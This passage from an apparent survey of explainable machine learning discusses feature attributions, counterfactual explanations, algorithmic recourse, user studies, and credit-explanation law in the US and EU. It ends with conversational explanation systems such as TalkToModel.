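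The experiment's result for raising a feature is partly due to how Bilodeau and colleagues interpreted the attributions. They took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output, as people often do in practice. That rule fails even for the linear loan score, where income has a negative attribution because it is below average, but raising it would still increase the score. The theorem covers every possible rule, so it does not have this weakness.

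Their remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The theorem does not apply to a counterfactual search because the search also runs the model on altered inputs.

Later work has avoided the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions from very simple functions. This does not by itself show that the new attributions predict how a model responds. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a separate limit: when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at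 once.

### The argument from everyday explanation

Many researchers favour counterfactuals for a different reason, which comes from studies of how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive. The argument that others have built on this goes as follows:

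1. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. A good answer cites a difference between the two cases.
3. A counterfactual explanation cites such a difference.
4. So counterfactual explanations explain better than lists of contributing features.

Miller defends the claims about questions and answers. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) is one of the works that go further and turn to counterfactual explanations, because they show which changes to the input would have led to another outcome.

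#### Do people always ask "why this rather than that"?

Miller uses "foil" for the alternative that a person has in mind when asking a why-question, which often goes unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael do it", and each version needs a different answer. Most of the writers Miller reviews think that every why-question has a foil, but Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity about how something fits into the world.

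Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. A refused applicant might ask why the lender refused them instead of approving them, why it refused them but approved their colleague, or why it refused them now but approved them last year. A counterfactual search is designed to answer the first question. SHAP with the colleague as the baseline is a better fit for the second, so attribution lists can be contrastive too.

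#### Is a difference enough for a good answer?

Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that a contrastive answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller's example is software that classifies arthropods. Six legs explain why the software labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, but not why it labelled it a beetle rather than a fly, because flies also have six legs. The advantage of contrastive answers is that they can leave out everything the two cases share.

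People also favour abnormal causes. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle disaster than the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. People also favour causes that would have had the same effect in somewhat different circumstances. A counterfactual right on the decision boundary fits this preference poorly, because a slight change in another feature can reverse the new classification.

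#### Does the counterfactual use the right foil?

When there are only two classes, a counterfactual has to use the other one, although a loan applicant might have been thinking of a smaller loan. With more classes, the condition h(x′) ≠ h(x) allows any class other than the original. In Miller's example, flies have five eyes, two wings and no stinger. Beetles differ from flies only in having two eyes, while bees differ in having four wings and a stinger. Suppose the software labels an image a fly and the user expected a bee. A search for the fewest changes will find that the animal would have been labeled a beetle if it had two eyes, which is true but does not tell the user why it was not labeled a bee.

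To solve this, the search should target the class the person expected, but then the system has to know which class that is. Miller warns that getting this class, the foil, from the person may be difficult or even infeasible. Reading the question as "why a fly rather than anything else?" does not help much, since a full answer would, as Lipton argues, have to list all the causes.

#### Does natural mean informative?

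An explanation can take the form people expect and still reveal almost nothing about the classifier. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives a precise test. The test starts with all the models the classifier could be, given its output for this input, and keeps only those for which the explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

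By this test, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth and informative about trees of limited depth. The same is true of a counterfactual that is merely some input in the other class, because a tree of unlimited depth can put that one input in the required class and still classify other inputs in any way.

The nearest counterfactual is much more useful because no smaller change would alter the decision. At the lender with the three-feature score, the nearest counterfactual was 5.5 more years in the job, at a distance of 1.83. The applicant can conclude that earning 18 more, a distance of 1.8, would not be enough on its own. Exact searches by integer programming guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual, but gradient-based searches do not. Günther and colleagues' added claim that practical methods never guarantee it is therefore too broad.

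People may also infer more from a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She concludes that if she earns $5,000 more a year and saves it, she will qualify at 34. Her plan assumes that neither the higher income nor being two years older will hurt her application. She would probably also assume that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as $14,000 exactly. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee any of this, and these assumptions can all be false for a random forest with a jagged decision boundary.

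Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative on its own but informative if it comes with either a region in which it stays valid or a region around the original input in which the same change works. An interval counterfactual provides the first kind of region. They propose that lenders describe such regions in plain language on an "explanation card". In their example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, they advise an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks, and add that more savings are fine but opening a checking account would invalidate the advice.

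The contrastive argument is therefore a good reason to expect people to find counterfactuals natural, but only experiments can show whether people learn more from them.

### What a single counterfactual leaves out

At the AND lender, removing the missed payment and removing the short history are equally small changes. Ties can occur with numerical features too. If the median absolute deviation of income at the three-feature lender were 12 instead of 10, earning 22 more and staying 5.5 more years in the job would both have a distance of 1.83. So would every mixture of the two that reaches the threshold.

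The organisation that made the decision usually chooses among these counterfactuals. Greene and colleagues consider what would happen if advertisers could bid to appear next to explanations. An employer might then earn more by telling a rejected applicant to learn Python than by mentioning another change that would also have led to an interview. It could also add unnecessary changes to the explanation to attract more advertisers, producing what Greene and colleagues call a "spam explanation".

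A counterfactual also gives no information about the features it does not change. The advice to stay 5.5 more years in the job does not mention debt, whereas the attribution list gives debt a value of −0.3. Because the counterfactual is a single point on the boundary, the applicant cannot use it to work out how much less income they would need after paying off part of the debt.

#### Classifiers trained to mislead

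A lender can exploit these gaps. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) used the fact that a gradient-based search can stop at a counterfactual that is not the nearest. They trained classifiers on loan and crime data so that the search would find counterfactuals at similar distances for a protected group and for everyone else, which makes the classifiers look fair to an auditor. But a small, fixed change to the data of people outside the protected group leads the search to a much closer counterfactual. In one illustration, the change is half a year in a male applicant's age.

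With this change, the favoured group's counterfactuals were 2 to 20 times closer, and the classifiers lost no accuracy. An auditor who checked the counterfactuals one by one would not detect the manipulation, because each of them does change the class. Slack and colleagues found that the search became more robust when they added noise to its starting point, let it change fewer features or used a simpler model. An exact search should also resist this attack, because it continues until it finds the nearest counterfactual. Attribution lists are not a safe alternative, because a dishonest lender can manipulate SHAP values too.

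### Necessity and sufficiency

The AND and OR lenders differ in a way that has a long history in philosophy. At the AND lender, the missed payment is necessary for the refusal, because without it the applicant would have got the loan. At the OR lender it is sufficient, because with a missed payment the lender refuses whatever the credit history. A Shapley value of one half can stand for either. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measure the two separately:

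$$\alpha = \Pr(\text{output changes} \mid \text{only feature } j \text{ changes})$$

$$\beta = \Pr(\text{output stays the same} \mid \text{feature } j \text{ stays fixed and the others vary})$$

Here α is the degree of necessity and β the degree of sufficiency. If all values of the other feature are equally likely, the missed payment has these scores:

| Lender | Shapley value | Necessity α | Sufficiency β |
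|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| OR | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Other definitions are possible. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) offers a framework that allows logical, probabilistic and causal versions, and points out that two ideas can be the same under a logical definition but differ under a probabilistic one.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to look for sufficient ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a related result, that each term of a Shapley value measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular set of others. Few features in real classifiers are both fully necessary and fully sufficient. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5, where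 all three features are 1. Changing a to 0 changes the output, so a is necessary. But a is not sufficient, because changing both b and c to 0 also changes the output, even if a stays at 1.

They then tested the top features from LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit. To test necessity, they searched for counterfactuals that change only the top feature. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and searched for counterfactuals that change the others. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, the search found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three. That comparison is somewhat uneven, since the search could change many more features outside the top three.

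The methods disagreed even more on a model with over 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. Rankings based on DiCE's counterfactuals put the features recorded at triage first. LIME put the patient's main complaint first, and SHAP put demographic features first. Analysts using different methods could therefore form very different views of the model.

Counterfactuals and attributions sometimes agree. *GradCFA* (2026) presents a method that produces both, and the feature it ranked most important was also SHAP's top feature on all three datasets. On the obesity dataset, that feature was weight, and holding it fixed reduced the share of valid counterfactuals to 0.18. Changing weight was therefore close to necessary for changing the class in that model.

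Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that people should get both kinds of explanation, and the two small lenders show how the combination can help. If the baseline applicant has neither problem, AND and OR are the only classifiers of two yes/no features that give the list ½, ½. The smallest counterfactual then distinguishes them, because it changes one feature for AND and both for OR. At the AND lender, neither the list nor the counterfactual alone would have identified the classifier.

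For more complex classifiers, an attribution list and a counterfactual leave many more possibilities open. Günther and colleagues (2025) note that if each explanation is uninformative on its own, combining any number of them is uninformative too. A lender with such a classifier would also have to state the region in which each explanation holds.

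## From explanation to action: recourse for the person decided about

Someone refused a loan mostly wants to understand the classifier in order to get the loan. Recourse is what a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The survey by Karimi and colleagues lists several competing definitions of recourse. One is a set of changes that the person can carry out, and another is the person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model. The survey's own definition requires that the person understand the decision and be able to act to change it. A counterfactual explanation helps the person understand the decision but leaves them to work out how to change it.

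### A profile is not a plan

One counterfactual for the applicant at the invented lender was an income of 52 instead of 30, with the same debt of 8 and 1 year in the job. Suppose the applicant acts on it by moving to a job that pays 52. Their time in the job drops to 0, and their new score is

0.05 × 52 − 0.10 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 − 2.0 = −0.2

The lender refuses them again. To get the loan straight after the move, they would need an income of 56. At 52, they would have to stay in the new job for a year before applying. If they instead stay with their current employer and get a raise after another year, an income of 48 is enough, because the extra year in the same job adds 0.2 to the score.

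Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use income and length of employment to show how a counterfactual can describe a classifier correctly but fail as advice. The counterfactual calls for a higher income with the other features held constant, but a person who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment.

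### The cheapest action instead of the nearest profile

Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual would describe a realistic situation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this idea into an optimisation over actions instead of profiles. They used a causal model to work out which profile each action would produce.

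Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves people whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this position save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's balance. The current data give U = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. Without the causal model, the applicant would appear to need a raise of $25,000.

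In general, the method solves

$$\arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

Here A is a set of actions, x is the person's current data, and x_A is the profile that results once the actions have had all their effects. The measure of effort counts only what the person changes directly, and divides each change by the range of that feature. By this measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance, although it produces a profile further from the original.

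Something similar happens at the invented lender if each extra year in the job brings a raise of 2. Each year then adds 0.2 to the score directly and 0.1 through income, so the applicant needs about 3.7 more years instead of the 5.5 in the nearest counterfactual. The resulting profile is farther away than the nearest counterfactual (a distance of 1.96 rather than 1.83), but the applicant reaches it almost two years sooner.

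Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if the changed features do not affect any others. Otherwise the person ends up with a different profile, which the classifier may or may not approve. They also prove that the intervention requiring the least effort never requires more effort than the action copied from the counterfactual. This follows from the definition, because the search covers every permitted action, including the copied one.

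They used German credit data to estimate how much effort the best intervention saves. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 refused applicants, actions copied from counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the best intervention when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These differences are real only if the causal model is right, and its equations came from linear regressions fitted to data. The effort measure also divides each change by the feature's range, which is a poor guide to how hard the change is for a particular person.

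A causal model has to specify how an action combines with what would have happened anyway. Someone who borrows from family to raise their bank balance can keep saving 30% of their salary, so the borrowed money adds to the savings instead of replacing them. The model also separates features that people can act on directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score. Job changes are harder to represent, because one action changes both income and years in the job. Karimi and colleagues left such actions to later work.

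The main obstacle is knowing the causal model, including which features affect which others and by how much. Karimi and colleagues concede that it is rarely known. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, still describe recovering the causal relationships as not always feasible, and note that researchers use substitutes such as plausibility. But even without a causal model, anyone who treats a counterfactual as a plan makes a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect one another or that people can hold the rest constant without effort. Both assumptions are wrong for income and years in the job.

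### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the use of counterfactuals as advice, and apply them to reason codes as well:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world.
- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for this decision, and not for the rest of the person's life.
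- The model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in a consistent direction and has only two outcomes.

Which feature is most useful to mention also depends on how long it would take to change. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job for six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait. But if they need credit now and can earn more immediately, income is the more useful feature to mention.

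The common scale reflects how much each feature varies in the lender's data, but applicants care about the money, effort and time a change takes, which vary between people. A rise in income from 30 to 52 could be a promotion already on offer or it could be impossible, and the lender cannot tell which from its data.

Explanations that focus on easily changed features can also hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. Barocas and colleagues worry that applicants would then wrongly believe the outcome had been within their control.

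The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who is about to move to a job with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in her current one because a lender values long employment. A higher income has benefits well beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change is "nearer". Features that the explanation leaves out can matter too. An applicant who is told only that she needs a higher income and less debt may change jobs to achieve both, without knowing that the lender also considers how long she has held her job.

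If the decision boundary is jagged, an applicant who overshoots the advice could end up worse off. Real lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help someone qualify for a cheap one, and the applicant may not realise that a cheaper loan was possible. The lender decides which outcome the explanation should lead to, and could choose the most profitable one.

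A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to give people more control would require them to give up privacy. The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose, but enough of them would reveal the model. At the invented lender, anyone who knows that the score is linear can calculate the whole decision boundary from three counterfactuals: 5.5 more years in the job, an income of 52, and no debt with an income of 36.

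### When the lender retrains its model

Recourse takes time, and the lender may have a new model when the applicant returns. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, for example after a recession or when borrowers start to behave differently. Suppose the applicant stays in the job for 5.5 more years, and the lender in the example has meanwhile changed the constant in its score from −2.0 to −2.2. The applicant scores −0.2, and the lender refuses them even though they did what the counterfactual described.

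According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. The promise could have a time limit.

People who follow the advice can make the model out of date. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts the insurance risk of a car. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so the model predicts a lower risk for minivans. A driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction without driving more safely. If many people do this, minivans stop being a sign of safe driving, and a model trained on the new data will no longer predict a lower risk for them.

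König and colleagues therefore propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. The invented lender might then recommend paying off debt, but recommend more years in the job only if staying there makes people more likely to repay. This requires even more causal knowledge than the method of Karimi and colleagues, because the causal model must include the outcome itself. König and colleagues also offer a weaker version that allows only actions that change causes of the outcome, but it still requires the causal graph.

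Such advice describes the classifier less completely because it leaves out changes that would alter the decision without being real improvements. König and colleagues would give people who want to audit or contest a decision a separate explanation that includes these changes. They also admit that real improvement may not be enough, since a lender with a fixed amount to lend may raise its threshold if many applicants improve.

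Keeping promises to applicants and recommending only real improvements address different parts of the problem, and the two could work together. A lender that has to keep its promises will lose money on applicants who improved only their score, so it has a reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay.

### Three experiments on reapplying

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) describe their experiments in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* as the first to test whether people seeking recourse do better with counterfactuals than with simpler explanations. By then, researchers had proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals.

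Participants acted as college career counsellors. Each task showed them the résumé of a student who had failed to get an internship and an explanation presented as feedback from the hiring manager. The résumé gave the student zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill. A logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the four skills then accepted or rejected the updated résumé.

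The plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Participants received a bonus of $0.05 for a successful plan that took two semesters, the minimum, and $0.01 for one that took three.

The counterfactual showed the nearest résumé that the classifier would accept. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Neither took the timetable into account, which let the researchers vary how well the explanation suited the student's circumstances:

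- With an aligned timetable, the courses in the counterfactual took two semesters. So did all seven combinations of courses that would lead to acceptance.
- With a misaligned timetable, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, and only one of the seven combinations took two. The most important skill had no course in the first semester.

The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with feature attributions, which showed the weight of each skill as a bar without a number. The third showed two counterfactuals side by side and added a semi-aligned timetable on which only one of them could be completed in two semesters. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation used in their experiment. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Upadhyay and colleagues analysed 100 participants in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third.

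Each cell in the table gives the result for the explanation named at the top of the column, followed by the result for reason codes. Where the difference in acceptance or speed was statistically significant, r gives its size. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

| | One counterfactual | Attributions | Two counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 88.1% vs 72.3% (r = 0.51) |
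| Semesters, aligned | 2.00 vs 2.08 (r = 0.38) | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.00 vs 2.01 |
| Semesters, semi-aligned | Not tested | Not tested | 2.13 vs 2.34 (r = 0.44) |
| Semesters, misaligned | 2.90 vs 2.47 (r = 0.61) | 2.62 vs 2.52 (r = 0.27) | 2.95 vs 2.36 (r = 0.75) |
| Preferred | 74% vs 26% | 76% vs 24% | 75% vs 25% |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to lead to more acceptances than reason codes, but a single counterfactual did not. It was slightly faster when it fit the timetable and much slower otherwise. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that roughly nine in ten took the extra semester, compared with about half under reason codes.

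Participants' comments suggest why. Most followed the counterfactual closely, even when it meant waiting. But when given reason codes, many moved on to the second most important skill if courses in the first came too late.

Attributions contain more information than reason codes, but they did not increase acceptance, and participants who received them were slightly slower on misaligned timetables. Some participants seem to have focused on the skill with the longest bar even though its courses came late.

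Giving participants two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points. Participants tended to choose a counterfactual that fitted the timetable if there was one, but they usually followed one even when neither fitted, and some felt that they had no choice. Two counterfactuals would therefore be best for a student who cares only about eventually getting the internship, while reason codes might be better for a student facing eviction.

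Upadhyay and colleagues emphasize the misaligned timetables most, because a real lender or employer never knows everything that matters to an applicant. This is reasonable, but they designed those timetables to make the counterfactual slow. The experiments therefore show that counterfactuals can mislead people in this way, but they don't measure how often this would happen in practice. The participants were also planning for imaginary students, and the classifier was simple, in that more stars were always better.

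The reason codes in these experiments were more helpful than those in a typical US credit notice. They listed the skills in order of their weight in the classifier, so participants knew which course would add most to the score. A lender following the official US interpretation instead ranks features by how far the applicant falls short of a reference group. The results support telling people how much each feature matters, but they do not show that existing credit notices work well.

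About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the alternative over reason codes. They liked the counterfactuals because they were specific and the attributions because they were visual. A designer who asked users which explanation they wanted would have chosen the slower one for students with a misaligned timetable.

### Single values or ranges

An interval counterfactual gives people more options than a single-value counterfactual. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether lay people also understand it better. They trained a random forest to approve or reject loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Each of 252 online participants saw explanations in one of six formats, which gave either single values or ranges in a table, a sentence or a set of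 number lines. Any combination of values within the ranges guaranteed approval.

Participants answered twelve questions, four of each of these kinds:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Will the system approve this new application?
- Which feature of this approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a rejection?

People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.3 out of 25, compared with 13.5) and were more satisfied with the explanations. Whether the explanation was a table, a sentence or number lines had no significant effect on understanding, but people with number lines finished about two minutes faster than those with sentences.

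Part of this large difference comes from the questions. People who see a range can tell whether an application inside it will succeed, but those who see a single value can't be sure about any other application. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they judged new applications by how close they were to the counterfactual, an assumption that often fails. The study shows that people can use the extra information in a range, and that many guess when they don't have it.

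VanNostrand and colleagues did not ask participants to make or carry out a plan. Ranges might not have solved the problem of the misaligned timetables, because an interval counterfactual still describes only the area around one profile. A range around a slow route to acceptance does not show a quick one that lies elsewhere.

### What the law requires

US credit law requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a decision, but not to tell them how to change it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the principal reasons. Barocas and colleagues (2019) add that the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a list of no more than four "key factors". Congress hoped that applicants would learn from the notices where their credit was deficient, but lenders need not explain how a feature counted against an applicant, let alone how much it would have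 to change. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is also an anti-discrimination law, and for that purpose applicants need to know what counted against them even if they cannot change it.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

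In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what information a person must receive about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand her score. An expert in a later proceeding thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. With this information, she could have calculated counterfactuals herself.

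The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling as a right to an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025) reports that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The judges did not consider a complex formula clear enough on its own, but accepted that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough.

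That last possibility brings the ruling close to counterfactual explanations, but the ruling does not create a right to a workable plan. The Court was concerned with whether people can understand and challenge a decision, and a counterfactual can help with both. If the lender says an income of 52 would have been enough, and the applicant already earns 52, the lender has used the wrong data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the right depends. Like the GDPR, Article 86 does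 not require the organisation to tell people what they could do to get a different decision.

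## Explanation by dialogue: how the systems work

An organisation that sends one fixed explanation has to guess what the recipient will want to know. The applicant at the invented lender might read that an income of 52 would have been enough, and then wonder whether a smaller raise would do if they also paid off their debt. A conversational explanation would let the applicant ask about that combination.

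### Why one explanation is not enough

The main argument for dialogue is that different questions need different methods, and no single output covers every category in Liao and colleagues' question bank. A dialogue system can pick a method for each question, and the person asking does not need to know that the methods exist.

There is also evidence that people want explanations through dialogue. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used methods like LIME and SHAP, typically by looking at the top five to eight features for a prediction. Eleven said they understood how LIME works, and none understood how any other method works.

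Of the 26 people, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four wanted a dialogue system to provide explanations without requiring them to write code, 23 wanted it to remember the context and allow follow-up questions, and 17 wanted it to choose the explanation method for them. Twenty-four wanted it to state how accurate each explanation is.

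The interviewees said what they wanted from a tool they had not yet tried, and they already worked with explanations rather than being loan applicants. Three of the five researchers then helped build such a tool, TalkToModel.

### Menus, commands and tool calls

The field is small. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, screened 1,339 publications on dialogue-based explanation and kept 14. The systems differ mainly in how they match a person's question to an explanation method.

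In a menu-driven dialogue, the person picks from a fixed list of questions, and each question runs a method the designers have attached to it. The system cannot misread a question, but people can ask only what is on the list. *XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) instead lets people type questions freely about a classifier of German credit data. The system looks for the closest match in a bank of known questions. If it finds no confident match, it shows the five most similar questions as a menu.

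Other systems, such as TalkToModel, translate free text into commands in a small formal language. These commands can be combined, so a person can ask which features matter most for one group of people, or how a change would affect that group.

The newest systems use a large language model that can call tools. The model receives a description of each available function, such as "explain why the classifier gave this output", and decides which function to call and with what inputs. Developers do not have to write a grammar or train a parser for each dataset. (A language model can also discuss an explanation without calling any tools. *Conversational Explanations* takes this approach: *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a system for free-form conversations about a single static explanation.)

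Here is how a dialogue with a tool-calling system could go at the invented lender:

| Applicant's question | What the system runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me? | SHAP, with the average applicant as the reference | Mostly your short time in the job (−0.6) and your income (−0.5), then your debt (−0.3) |
| What would get me approved? | A counterfactual search | 5.5 more years in the job, or an income of 52 |
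| What if I paid off my debt instead? | The classifier, with a debt of 0 | Still a refusal, with a score of −0.3 |
| And if I earned more as well? | Nothing yet, because the amount is missing | How much more? |
| 6 more | The classifier, with a debt of 0 and an income of 36 | Approval, with a score of exactly 0 |

The last answer is correct only because the system kept the revised debt from earlier in the dialogue. With the original debt of 8, an income of 36 scores −0.8, and the system would have told the applicant that the extra income did not help.

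Treating a profile as a plan causes problems in a dialogue too. If the applicant asks about moving to a job that pays 52, a system that changes only the income will wrongly predict approval, because it ignores that the move resets the applicant's time in the job.

### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can discuss any classifier of tabular data. The system handles a question in four steps.

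The process starts with the utterance, the question as the person typed it, such as "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?"

Next, a language model translates the utterance into a command, called a parse. The parse of this question is `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. A grammar defines the operations, the inputs each one takes and how they combine. Feature names come from the dataset, so if the data contains only age and income, those are the only valid names. To train the language model, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 question templates with their parses and filled them in with each dataset's features and values, which typically gave 20,000 to 40,000 examples. While the model writes a parse, the system blocks every continuation that would break the grammar. This guarantees that the command will run, but it may not be the command the person meant.

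Separate operations handle follow-up questions by retrieving the last filter or command. If the person now asks "What do you predict for them?", the system can reuse the filter for people over 35.

In the third step, the system executes the command. It uses DiCE for counterfactuals, and it describes the classifier's typical mistakes by training a shallow decision tree to predict them. For feature importance, it computes SHAP values and four versions of LIME and chooses among them automatically. Each explanation φ ranks the features, and the system measures how much the output f changes when it adds random noise to the top-ranked ones:

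$$\text{Faith}(\phi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k) \right|$$

Here m_k is 1 for the k features that φ ranks highest and 0 for the rest, ε_n is the nth of N noise samples, and K is half the number of features, rounded down. The system chooses the explanation with the highest total. If two totals are nearly equal, it chooses the explanation that is more stable under small changes to the input.

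This choice spares people a decision that most of the interviewed practitioners did not want to make, but it has drawbacks. Because the noise is small, the test favors explanations that rank features by how sensitive the output is to them near the input. SHAP compares the input with a reference that may be far away, so it can score worse on this test even when its ranking is correct for that comparison. Someone who asks about two patients could also get a SHAP ranking for one and a LIME ranking for the other.

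In the last step, the system replies by inserting the results of each operation into that operation's template. When a user asks how important body mass index (BMI) is for patients over 30, the system gives the feature's average rank, 2.86 out of 8, with a confidence interval. Slack and colleagues chose templates to prevent the system from generating made-up information.

#### How well it worked

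Slack and colleagues tested the parser on questions that crowdworkers had reworded. The largest version got the whole parse right for 76.8% of questions about diabetes data, 66.4% about data on reoffending and 63.5% about German credit data. Later papers tend to cite only the 76.8%. On questions whose parse used combinations of operations absent from the training examples, accuracy was between 24% and 51%.

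The researchers then compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in machine learning. Everyone used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, with "Could not determine" as one of the options.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
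|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

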